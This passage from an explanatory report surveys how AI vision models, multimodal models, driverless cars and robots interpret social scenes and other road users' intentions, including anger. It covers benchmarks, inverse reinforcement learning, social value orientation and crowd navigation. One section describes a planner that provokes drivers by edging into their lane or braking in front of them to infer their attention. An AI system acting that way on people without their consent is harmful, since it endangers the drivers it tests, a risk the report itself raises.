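| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Acting together | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Intensity | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Many vision models predicted the size of the scene about as well as the raters' agreement allowed. They were much worse at predicting whether people were acting together and how intense the action was. Most vision models were also bad at telling whether people faced each other, but CLIP was unusually good at it.

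Architecture, size, training data and training objective made no clear difference, but publicly available models differ in many ways at once, which could hide the effect of any one of them. Models trained on recordings from cameras that infants wore on their heads did relatively well but still fell short, so a child's view of the world doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

The captions' success is less impressive than it looks, because the people who wrote them had already understood the scenes and had been asked to describe the "actions and interactions" of the people in each clip. Shuffling a caption's words made little difference to most scores, which suggests that the language models relied mainly on individual words such as "talking".

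A low score shows only that a weighted sum fitted on 200 clips couldn't extract the information. The vision model may still contain it. The ratings also record only observers' impressions, which can be wrong.

### Twelve numbers

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used the same clips and five of the ratings to investigate what the models were missing. They used one program to estimate each person's posture and another to estimate how far away each person was. Together these gave the 3D positions of 45 points on each body, or 270 numbers for two people. A formula using these numbers outperformed 99% of the vision models at predicting whether the two people faced each other, and 98% at predicting whether they were interacting physically. Only the first advantage was statistically significant.

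Qin and Isik then kept only the position (x, y, z) and facing direction (dx, dy, dz) of each of the two people, 12 numbers in all. This changed the correlations by only 0.03 on average. When they added the 12 numbers to the vision models' embeddings, the mean correlation for "agents facing" rose by 0.29, and 99% of the models improved. The gain was 0.15 for communicating and 0.08 for physical interaction.

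A version without depth, which kept only positions and directions within the picture, did much worse, with correlations on average 0.29 below those of the full set of body points. This is because people can seem to face each other in a picture when they don't. Suppose one person stands three metres from the camera and looks right, while another stands eight metres away and one metre further to the right, and looks left. They seem to face each other in the picture, but the nearer person would have to turn almost 80 degrees to look at the other. The version without depth also fails when two people face each other along the camera's line of sight, because their directions almost vanish in the picture.

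The clips evidently contained the missing information, since Qin and Isik's programs calculated it from them. The vision models had also trained on huge collections of pictures, which must include many people facing each other. So the problem was probably that the models lacked any representation in which depth and direction are easy to use, more than that they lacked examples.

The internal embeddings of the program that estimates posture predicted the ratings worse than the average vision model's did, even though the program calculates body positions from them. The network must contain much of the relevant information, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A machine can learn to extract it, because the posture and depth programs are themselves trained networks. They differ from the other models in what their training required them to output.

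A driverless car's perception module already outputs something like these 12 numbers for nearby vehicles. Those numbers may be enough to work out which car is following which, but Qin and Isik expect that inferring motives and intentions will take more. They also averaged each person's position over the whole clip. Doing the same for a car would erase most of the swerving that makes its driver look angry.

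### A cheap repair

Garcia and Isik tried to teach existing models which scenes people find alike. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 participants, who watched three clips at a time and picked the odd one out based on what the people in the clips were doing. If someone picks clip C, that implies they find A and B more similar to each other than either is to C.

The researchers then trained the models to arrange their embeddings in the same way. Let d(A, B) be the distance between the embeddings of clips A and B. The first part of the loss function is

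max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + 0.2).

This is zero once A is closer to B than to C by at least 0.2. Until then, training enforces the individual choice by pulling A and B together and pushing A and C apart. The second part shapes the overall arrangement of the clips. It takes 24 at a time and trains the model to make the distances between them correlate with people's judgments of how different they are. Garcia and Isik froze the original model and trained small additions to it, amounting to less than 2% of its parameters.

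They tested the result on 50 clips that the model hadn't seen in this training. For V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the model, R², the squared correlation between the model's distances and people's, rose from 0.058 to 0.165. People's own judgments were noisy, so the highest achievable R² was 0.213. The retrained model did better than the best caption-reading program, which had an R² of 0.134.

The method also worked on three other types of model trained in quite different ways. When Garcia and Isik replaced the human judgments with judgments calculated from the captions, V-JEPA 2.1 reached only 0.123. The human judgments therefore contained useful information that the captions lacked.

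Qin and Isik had described "a fundamental gap in the representations learned by current architectures". After the repair, it is hard to blame the architecture for this particular gap, because the same architecture got most of the way to the ceiling with nearly all its parameters unchanged. The 200 training clips last only ten minutes in total, which is surely too little to teach a network from scratch what comfort or rivalry looks like. Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception is a "latent property" of video models: the models already contain the information and need only a little training to make it usable.

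This is probably right for the judgments they tested, and it supports the idea that systems often represent their examples badly. But the odd-one-out task didn't require predicting what someone will do next, so the result doesn't show whether the same architectures can do that.

The repaired model also did better on PHASE, a set of animations very unlike its training clips. Each shows two geometric shapes interacting, without faces or bodies. Garcia and Isik trained a simple classifier on the model's embeddings of 400 animations and tested it on another 100. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 55% with the original model's embeddings. People agree with each other about 83% of the time. Garcia and Isik call this "zero-shot" transfer, which is a loose use of the term because the classifier trained on 400 labelled examples, but it had the same examples for both models. The result is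 encouraging for driving, where faces are seldom visible.

The repaired model's embeddings also became better at predicting how pleasant and how intense a scene was, although its training included no ratings of either. However, all 245 people who supplied the judgments came through one American university's recruitment platform, and their average age was 19.5. People elsewhere might group the same scenes differently.

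### Tests from infant psychology

Predicting what someone will do in a new scene is harder than recognising that two scenes are alike. In 2021, two groups of researchers adapted experiments with infants to test this kind of prediction.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests models on scenes of simple shapes moving around a grid. A model first sees eight short episodes in which, for example, an agent always chooses the same one of two objects. It then sees two possible endings, one consistent with the agent's earlier behaviour and one not. The model passes if its surprise, measured as its largest prediction error, is greater for the inconsistent ending. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

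The training episodes show the behaviours in the test separately, not together. In some, an agent crosses the grid to reach a single object. In others, it chooses its favourite of two objects that are right next to it. In the test, the agent has to cross the grid to reach its favourite of two objects.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three learned models, all of which had mastered their 28,000 or so training episodes. The models were about 99% accurate at recognising that an agent takes a short path to its goal. On tests of the agent's preferences, two of them scored 48%, no better than guessing, because they usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26% because it had learned to go by where the favourite object usually was instead of which object it was. Five-month-old infants do better in a similar experiment. After watching a hand repeatedly reach for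 one of two toys, they expect it to reach for the same toy when the toys have swapped places.

Two of the models also predicted efficient behaviour from agents that had already been taking needless detours. They had learned to predict short paths, but not to adjust that prediction based on an agent's past behaviour.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compares a learned model with one that uses inverse planning. Its 3D animations show agents dealing with walls, ramps and gaps. The learned model, ToMnet-G, predicts an agent's path from examples of its earlier behaviour. The inverse-planning model, BIPaCK, simulates the physics and works out which preferences and levels of effort would explain that behaviour. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model correctly rated the inconsistent ending as more surprising. Individual people scored 0.91 on average.

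| What the training left out | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One type of trial | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| One whole scenario | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The learned model matched people on familiar types of trial and did much worse on new ones. It did worst when Shu and colleagues trained it without the trials in which an agent passes straight through a wall. Tested on those trials, it rated the impossible path as less surprising than a possible one in 95% of pairs. Nothing in its training showed that walls are solid in quite this way, and going through one is the shortest route.

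BIPaCK had large advantages, though. The researchers gave it a physics simulator, a planner and the assumption that agents want objects. Both models in the table also received exact descriptions of the scene instead of pictures. The results show that a theory of how agents behave can work in new situations if somebody builds it in and describes each scene accurately. A car on a real road has neither advantage. Shu and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to learn such a simulator from raw video.

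These learned models were small, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applied an explicit model of agents to all five of BIB's task sets. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that other researchers tried transformers, the architecture behind most large models today. It argues that infants have an advantage because they learn core concepts first and build on them, whereas most AI models learn everything at once.

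*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) also questions how surprise is measured. A model's total prediction error may come from an irrelevant difference between two videos, so the paper measures the error only where and when the impossible event is visible. It tests expectations about physical objects, not agents, but the same doubt applies to the older tests.

### Leading models on social video

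The Johns Hopkins studies used mostly open models, and few that can discuss their visual input. The leading multimodal models of 2026 can answer questions about video. On average, they do about as well as people on some tests of social understanding, but they still have specific weaknesses.

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about 630 recorded episodes of people interacting. The questions covered what was happening, what someone felt or needed, and how and when to respond. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest at 85.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.1%. Five people who answered a random sample of 300 questions averaged 84.8%.

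The models did worst on questions about whether and when to respond. The best model got 66.7% of these right, compared with 79.4% for people. When models chose the right answer about timing, about half of their explanations had weak support in the video or contradicted it, compared with about 8% for other multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore identify what someone needs but miss the right moment to act.

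The overall scores also include correct answers that don't depend on watching the video. Hu and colleagues found that one smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 64% of the questions right without any video and 77% with the full video. Many of its correct answers seem to come from knowledge of people learned from text, or from clues in the wording of the questions.

In another mixed result, fine-tuning an even smaller model on 3,657 examples raised its overall score from 48% to 73% but lowered its score on timing from 40% to 32%. So although fine-tuning quickly improved similarity judgments, it may not improve every social skill.

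Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, found a much larger gap. They asked 8,000 questions about real videos, covering how things move and what people are trying to do. The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 57% of the time, compared with an average of 91% for 11 people. The models date from 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since. The human scores may also be too high, because the people answered while helping to build the benchmark.

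The study is more useful for showing where the models went wrong. For 200 of the questions, Gu and colleagues added a simpler question to check whether a model could see what it needed to answer the original. Six of the seven models they tested got 70% to 86% of the simpler questions right, but scored 32 to 50 percentage points lower on the original ones. This resembles the recalls in which a Waymo detected a school bus or a flood and then handled it badly.

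Gu and colleagues also compared questions about intentions with questions about physical movement in the same videos. The models were not clearly worse at either kind. This is some evidence against the view that the models' problem is specific to theory of mind, since they had similar trouble with objects.

Training a small model on 1,409 examples about intentions raised its score on questions about intentions by 7.3 points. Training it on the same number of examples about movement raised that score by 4.3 points, so learning how things move also seems to help a model work out what people are trying to do.

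Models also still struggle to reason about things that didn't happen. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose plot branches according to the player's choices, so the researchers could check what would have followed from a different choice. They also changed the names of characters and places so that models couldn't rely on recalling online guides to the game.

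The eight models did fairly well at recognising intentions and predicting behaviour. They struggled to work out what would have happened if a character had acted differently, or which earlier event had led to an outcome. The right answers depend on what the game's writers decided, and real people might act differently. But a driver with an angry motorist behind has to make a similar comparison between moving over and staying put, while the other driver is still reacting. These tests only ask about recorded scenes, so a model's answers can't change what the people do next.

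## How do cars and robots estimate another person's intentions, and can they detect anger?

A driverless car has to predict the movements of people who are also reacting to it. Developers usually use a *trajectory forecaster*, a learned model that predicts where each nearby road user will go but not why. Other methods estimate causes of the movement that can't be observed directly, such as whether a driver is paying attention or how much they care about the people around them. Researchers have tested several of these methods, mostly in simulators, on recordings or in single rooms, and none of the tests involved an angry driver.

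### Forecasting paths

A forecasting model takes in a map of the lanes and a short history of where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian has been. In Waymo's public forecasting benchmark, the history covers about one second, and the model predicts a handful of possible paths for each road user over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. Engineers train the model on recorded traffic, which shows what each road user did next, so nobody has to label the correct answers by hand.

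Engineers usually measure two errors in a predicted path. The *average displacement error* is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the path, and the *final displacement error* is that distance at the end of the path. Engineers average each error over all the road users in a test, so common manoeuvres dominate the result.

Suppose a test includes 1,000 cars, of which 990 stay in their lane and 10 swerve. Forecaster A is off by 1 metre on the cars that stay in their lane and 15 metres on the cars that swerve. Forecaster B is off by 1.2 metres and 3 metres. A's average error is 1.14 metres and B's is about 1.22, so A looks better even though it misses every swerve.

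Scoring several predicted paths can hide the same failure, because many benchmarks count only the path closest to what happened. A forecaster that predicts six paths gets full credit if one is the right swerve, even if it gave that path a probability of one in a thousand. A planner that uses this probability will probably ignore the swerve. Some benchmarks therefore score the probabilities too. Separate results for each type of manoeuvre would also reveal more than an overall average.

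In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) argue that large learned forecasters can be too slow for real-time use and too opaque for safety-critical use. They prefer a small model of what a person wants, which needs no training data. The older *social force model* is simpler still. It treats people as attracted to their goals and repelled by obstacles and other people. It is easy to run, but people don't always move as its rules predict.

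### Learning what drivers want

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the idea of inverse planning to recorded behaviour. Engineers list the features of a path that a driver might care about, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. They assume that the driver gives each feature a weight and prefers paths with a high weighted total, called the *reward*. A program then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable, using

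P(path) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …),

where each f measures one feature of the path and each w is its weight. Brian Ziebart, who complained to Davey about overconfident models, led the work that introduced this version of the method.

The weights may carry over to new places, which would help in rare situations. A driver who cares little about keeping a distance on one road probably cares little about it on another, so a car that has learned this weight can sensibly guess how that driver will behave at a junction that isn't in its recordings.

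But the program can find weights only for features on the list. Suppose a driver overtakes and brakes hard to punish the car behind. If the list doesn't include the effect on other people, the program has to attribute the braking to another feature, perhaps a preference for driving slowly. It would then predict that the driver will keep driving slowly, when they may speed off.

### A number for selfishness

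*Social value orientation* is a number for how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. Psychologists measure it by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated it from the way people drive. They write it as an angle φ in the formula

utility = cos φ × (reward to self) + sin φ × (reward to other).

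An egoistic driver, at 0°, counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, counts both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, counts the other person's gain as a loss.

Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If an oncoming driver brakes to let the car through, the driver loses 1 unit of reward and the car gains 2. The driver's utility from braking is then −cos φ + 2 sin φ, which is positive if φ is above about 27°, so a prosocial driver will brake and an egoistic one won't. To turn safely, the car has to determine whether the driver's φ is above that threshold.

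The formula can also represent spite. If braking hard in front of someone leaves a driver 1 unit worse off and the other person 2 units worse off, the driver's utility is −cos φ − 2 sin φ. This is negative for an egoistic driver, who gains nothing from the other person's loss, but positive for a competitive driver at −45°.

As traffic moves, Schwarting and colleagues' planner repeatedly calculates the path a driver would take under various values of φ and estimates φ as the value that best fits the driver's actual path. After each estimate, it solves for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. This gives a plan for the car and a forecast for everyone else. Finding an equilibrium usually means repeatedly adjusting each driver's plan to the others', which can take too long, so the researchers rewrote the problem as a single optimisation.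 They used inverse reinforcement learning to derive the reward functions from recordings of real traffic.

They tested the forecasts on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline assumed that other cars would simply keep to their lanes.

| Forecast | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Interacting drivers, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Best fixed φ for each merge | 0.821 |
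| φ estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The researchers report this as a 25% reduction in error, but the errors in the table are squared, so the reduction in distance is about 13%. Part of the gain came from treating the drivers as responding to each other. Estimating φ cut the squared error by about a fifth compared with the egoistic version.

φ seems to describe what a driver is doing at a given moment, and not necessarily the driver's personality. In one merge, a driver in the main lane first appeared egoistic and left no room, then seemed more prosocial within about three seconds as they dropped back, and appeared egoistic again once the other car was in, but people don't change character that quickly. Almost any adjustable number that tracked a driver's willingness to make room might have improved the forecast.

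The estimate also arrives late. In a simulated merge with an altruistic driver at 80°, it was inaccurate until the two cars had to negotiate, then quickly converged on the right value and drifted away again afterwards. A car therefore can't learn much about a driver's selfishness by watching them drive along an empty lane.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) also objects that many rewards in traffic don't divide neatly into one's own and the other person's. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so a driver who brakes may look considerate when they are only protecting their own car. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses the same angle in a planner that yields to pedestrians, but avoids searching for an equilibrium because that can take a long time to compute.

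### Nudging a driver to see what happens

If watching another driver reveals little, a car can act to provoke a reaction that reveals more. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that does this. It might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there slows down.

The planner keeps a probability b for each possible state of the driver and measures its overall uncertainty by the *entropy*,

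H = −Σ b log b.

If "attentive" and "distracted" each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If the driver's reaction shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. For every action it considers, the planner predicts how each type of driver would react and how far the entropy would fall. It favours actions that the two types would react to very differently, and balances this against making progress and avoiding collisions.

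Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried it in a simple driving simulator, paying attention to the road in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. In some runs the simulated car only watched them. In others it probed their attention by edging into their lane, braking lightly in front of them or creeping into an intersection, and it backed off when the driver seemed distracted. Averaged over all the runs, the system gave "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when they weren't. Probing gave more accurate estimates than watching for both attentive and distracted drivers.

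Sadigh and colleagues introduce their idea with the example of an aggressive driver who will never make room, but they didn't test aggressive drivers. Their model of a distracted driver was also partly guesswork, because they learned a general model from recorded simulator drives and then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions by hand.

Probing an angry driver could be a serious mistake, because one of the three probes is to brake lightly in front of the car behind, which a tailgater could easily take as a provocation. In simulator experiments by Stephens and Groeger, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Higher Status People Are Meaner Drivers*, drivers in anger-provoking situations got dangerously close to slower cars in front, especially those with learner plates. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed,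 and that they hadn't checked whether people would accept being probed. Their model assumes that the driver's state doesn't change during the encounter. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) makes the same assumption seven years later and tests its method only in simulation.

A similar problem can arise inside the car. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers cars that explain manoeuvres to their drivers and prepare them to take over. Such a car influences the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Feng argues that established findings about drivers' attention may not fully apply to these cars, because those findings depend on how researchers made the observations and on what the assistance changed.

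### Losing confidence in a prediction

People sometimes behave in ways that no model on the list predicts. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built a robot that becomes less confident in its forecasts when this happens. They started with the formula from the maze experiments, in which β measures how consistently a person picks the best action, but treated β as the robot's confidence in its own model. A person who takes a detour may be responding rationally to something the robot hasn't detected.

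Suppose the robot's model assumes that someone is walking to a door, and at each step they can go straight (value 0) or turn aside (value −1). The model gives turning aside a probability of about 0.005% if β is 10, and 49% if β is 0.05. If the two values of β start out equally likely, five straight steps raise the probability that β is 10 to about 97%. A single step to the side then reduces it to about 0.3%. In this example, confidence builds gradually but drops after one unexpected step, which is what a cautious designer would want.

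When β is low, the forecast spreads out in all directions and the robot leaves more room. The robot gradually discounts old evidence, so its confidence can recover. Fisac and colleagues planned paths with a 1% threshold for the estimated probability of a collision.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone with four rotors. When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, adjusting β made little difference. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the version that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its goal sooner than the versions with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, both of which came closer to the walker. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds faster.

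Because these were recordings, the walkers couldn't react to the drone. The researchers deliberately assumed that people wouldn't react, so that the drone would never rely on a person to get out of its way.

If the car behind a driverless car starts moving in ways that make no sense for someone going somewhere, β falls and the driverless car gives it more space. But tailgating and weaving make sense for someone in a hurry. If the model includes being in a hurry as an option, β may stay high until the driver does something only an angry person would do. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate its confidence jointly with a driver's type, such as "distracted", "cautious" or "aggressive", but they did not test drivers or these types.

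### What anger does to driving

To recognise another driver's anger from the outside, a car would need to know how anger changes driving. Su, Woodman and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance*, combined 34 studies with 1,731 participants on a closely related question, how aggressive driving differs from ordinary driving. Across eight of the studies, with 639 participants, aggressive drivers went 5.32 km/h faster than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 3.27 to 7.37 km/h). Across five studies with only 136 participants, they made 2.51 times more errors (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 3.71). Su and colleagues suggest that these findings could support an in-car monitor for aggressive driving.

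Aggressive drivers aren't necessarily angry, though. *Situational (state) anger and driving* tested anger more directly. Fifteen people drove twice in a simulator, once after recalling an event that had made them angry and once after recalling a neutral one. When angry, they drove through more yellow lights. They also tended to drive faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anger didn't affect how well they handled emergencies. With 15 drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

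Other research also links anger to speed more clearly than to crashes. In *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving*, people who were more easily angered on the road were more likely to speed but hadn't had more accidents. How they expressed the anger mattered more for safety. *Driving anger dimensions and their relationship with aberrant driver behavior in Lebanon* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.179 between driving anger and errors, which means that anger accounts for only about 3% of the differences in how many errors drivers make.

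Drivers may not know that they are angry. *Am I Really Angry?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 30 people drove in a simulator after being made to feel low, medium or high anger. The mildly angry drivers sped but didn't recognise their emotion. If a detector were trained on drivers' own reports, some of the angry examples would therefore be labelled "calm".

### Why speeding doesn't reveal anger

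These studies estimate the way angry or aggressive people drive. A detector has to estimate the reverse, the probability that a driver is angry given how they are driving. The two can be very different, because most people who speed aren't angry.

Suppose that calm drivers on a motorway average 100 km/h, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 10 km/h, and that 1% of all drivers are angry. If anger adds 5.32 km/h, as aggression did in Su and colleagues' analysis, about 17% of the angry drivers will be going faster than 115 km/h, compared with about 7% of the calm ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a driver going that fast is angry is

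(0.01 × 0.17) / (0.01 × 0.17 + 0.99 × 0.07), or about 2.5%.

An alarm set to go off at 115 km/h would miss five in six angry drivers, and 97 or 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. Even if 10% of drivers were angry, nearly four in five alarms would be false.

People drive fast for many ordinary reasons. In *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), about half of drivers say they go at a similar speed to others, so a fast driver may just be in fast traffic. Speeding up at a yellow light is also a poor sign of anger. In AAA Northeast's *AAA Study Finds 96% of Drivers Admit to Driving Aggressively*, 82% of drivers admitted that in the past year they had sped up as a light was changing to red.

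A combination of signs works much better, as in the example of a driver who tailgates, weaves and holds down the horn. But the figures in that example are invented, and nobody has good ones to replace them. Engineers would need to know how often calm, hurried and angry drivers do each of these things, and how often the signs occur together. Researchers can make someone angry in a simulator, but that doesn't show how common anger is on a particular road. The Virginia Tech recordings come closer because they include both the driver's face and the car's movements, although researchers could record only visible emotions. A language model might also supply rough figures from what people have written about angry drivers.

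Even good figures would go out of date. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds almost all drivers experience road rage* reports that since 2016, honking out of anger has risen by 47% while tailgating has fallen by 24%. The figures would also vary by place, since Steinbach and colleagues found that the best predictor of how aggressively someone drives is how aggressively others in their area drive. Tailgating would therefore be weaker evidence of anger in a city where it is common.

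Anger may be easier to detect in a car's own driver, because sensors in the cabin can measure heart rate, breathing and eye movements. A driverless car can't measure these in the driver behind it.

### Does the car need to know?

One answer is that the car needs to predict only what the other driver will do. If a tailgater is likely to cut in and brake, the car should let them pass, whether they are angry, late for work or drunk. In the invented example, the sensible response stayed the same even when anger became much less likely. Schwarting's angle and Sadigh's probabilities improve predictions without any estimate of emotion. Leaving emotions out also helps because researchers find them hard to measure and drivers can misjudge their own.

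The case for representing a driver's anger is that anger lasts. If a driver held down the horn a minute ago and is now sitting quietly alongside, a person would still be wary, but a forecaster that receives only one second of history would treat the car like any other.

Whether the driverless car itself caused the other driver's anger also matters. If the car's prediction uses only the fact that the driver behind tends to follow closely, the car may slow down to make a possible crash less severe. But if the driver is angry because the car is slow, slowing down could make things worse, and moving over would be better. A prediction based only on past behaviour doesn't show which response is better unless the recordings include both responses and what the other driver did next.

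The second answer seems closer to what a car needs, but it doesn't require anything like a human understanding of anger. A hidden variable could rise when another driver shows hostility, fade over several minutes, and change the forecast of how that driver will respond to each of the car's possible actions. Engineers could call it "risk of retaliation" without mentioning feelings. They would still have to decide which events raise or lower it, and a theory of why people get angry is a good source of candidates. Waymo addressed its school-bus fault with a simple rule, but no such rule covers every hostile driver.

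### What cars tell each other by moving

Drivers also send signals on purpose. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* distinguishes explicit communication, such as honking, from implicit communication through a vehicle's movements. The computer scientist Barry Brown, who said that Autopilot couldn't judge other drivers by their movements, studied the implicit kind in 2023 with Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen. They analysed videos of traffic from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States, and identified five elements that road users combine to make offers, accept them, ask for something or show that they are in a hurry. These are gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. For example, a driver can slow down to offer someone a gap, or refuse by closing the gap.

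Driverless cars send such signals whether or not anyone designed them to. Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen also studied videos of Waymo and Tesla cars that members of the public had posted online. The cars sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when others gave way to them. In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb as a driverless car slows down. The adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for about 11 seconds. When they finally start to cross, it sets off, and they jump back.

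The car may have slowed because its software was unsure what the family would do. The family took the stop to mean "you go first", and its length made the offer more convincing. Slowing down when uncertain, which both Ziebart and Koopman recommend, can therefore mislead other people in traffic, because they treat it as a message. Brown chose from videos that people thought worth posting, so his examples show how such misunderstandings happen but not how often.

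Misread signals may also contribute to crashes. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of traffic incidents in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the driverless car in 57% of the crashes. They say many of these happened because the car did something the driver behind didn't expect. They give no comparable figure for human-driven cars, which also get rear-ended.

Other drivers' behavior can reveal something about the road rather than about the drivers themselves. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of a driver who sees cars in the next lane slow to a stop and infers that a pedestrian is crossing out of sight. Researchers have built this inference into automated cars, which use other drivers as extra sensors. Such a car has to infer why the others stopped, whereas a model that merely copies the cars around it does not.

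*To Signal or Not to Signal?* models how a driver joining a lane decides when to signal without knowing whether the driver already in it is attentive or intends to make room. The joining driver calculates the payoff of each action for every combination of attention and intention, then weights the payoffs by how likely each combination is. Treating attention and intention as separate hidden states helps because a driver who blocks a gap without noticing needs a different response from one who blocks it on purpose. A flash of the indicator may be enough for the first, but the second has already seen it and chosen not to make room.

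### Robots that freeze in a crowd

A robot moving among pedestrians faces the same difficulties at lower speed and in tighter spaces. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. A robot forecasts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all of those places. In a dense enough crowd, every path crosses a place where someone might go, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a person could easily walk through.

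Lu and colleagues ran their experiments in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres, or about 52 square metres. Their forecasts covered the next three seconds, in which a person walking at 1.42 metres a second can move 4.3 metres. If the robot cannot predict the person's direction, it has to allow for a circle of about 57 square metres, which is larger than the room.

Better forecasts of each person can shrink these areas, but Trautman and Krause argued that this isn't enough. In a packed corridor, even a perfect forecast of where people would go if the robot weren't there may leave no gap. People get through because others make room for them, so the forecast has to include how people will react to the robot.

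Their *cooperative prediction* treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It begins with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then reduces the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close:

P(all paths together) ∝ (product of the separate forecasts) × (a penalty factor for each close encounter).

In the most probable combination, everybody usually gives way a little. The robot follows its own part of that combination and predicts that the others will follow theirs.

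Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested this in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. With nearly one person per square metre, a version of the cooperative method did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't assume cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler method that reacted only to the robot's immediate surroundings failed once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. This evidence is unusually strong because the robot moved among real people at lunch instead of being tested on recordings, though it comes from only one place.

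Lu and colleagues encountered the freezing problem again in their 2026 laboratory test. A robot patrolled a room while up to five people walked between goals that it didn't know. The system estimated each person's goal and a value of β, much as Fisac and colleagues' system had. It then simulated 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. A forecast for one person took about eight milliseconds, around 300 times faster than a basic version on an ordinary processor.

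With several people in the room, the robot was at first too cautious, because the forecasts of their movements filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still would not suddenly set off at high speed. The robot then moved among five people at an average of 0.7 metres a second. The assumption is reasonable for adults walking around a laboratory, but it treats a rare event as practically impossible. A robot using it in a supermarket would not allow for a child who has been standing by a shelf and suddenly runs.

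There were also some near misses, which Lu and colleagues blame on inaccurate tracking and differences between the model and how people really moved. They noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, a reaction their model didn't include. Some of the safe passages may therefore have been due to the people. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with a cooperative planner and no measure of how comfortable people felt, so the test mainly shows that detailed forecasts can be made fast enough for a moving robot to use.

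Relying on people to cooperate is risky, because a pedestrian looking at a phone won't step aside for a robot that expects it. People may also learn that a cautious machine always gives way. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* argues that people will take advantage of this only if they care more about the time they save than about breaking a social rule, and how much they mind breaking it may depend on who else is watching. A forecast that assumes cooperation would be most misleading about a driver who wants to punish the self-driving car in front. It would predict that this driver will leave room, so the car might pull into a gap the driver is about to close.

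## Can a system tell that a situation is unlike its training data?

A driverless car that can't work out what another driver wants could still leave more room if it detected that the situation was unfamiliar. Engineers hope that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can identify such situations. Nearly every method computes a *score* for how unusual an input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The methods differ in what they measure, but none measures danger directly.

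### Five ways to score an input

The simplest score comes from a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. It computes a number z for each category it knows and turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(category k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

A low probability for even the most probable category may indicate an unfamiliar input, but unfamiliar inputs can also receive high probabilities. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs processes a picture of an aeroplane and computes scores of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The softmax formula converts these scores into a 98% probability for "cat", so the picture isn't flagged as unfamiliar. The probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must add up to one, so the network can't assign any probability to "neither".

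Other methods compare embeddings. A *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from the new input's embedding to the closest one from the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* starts from the average of a category, and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little:

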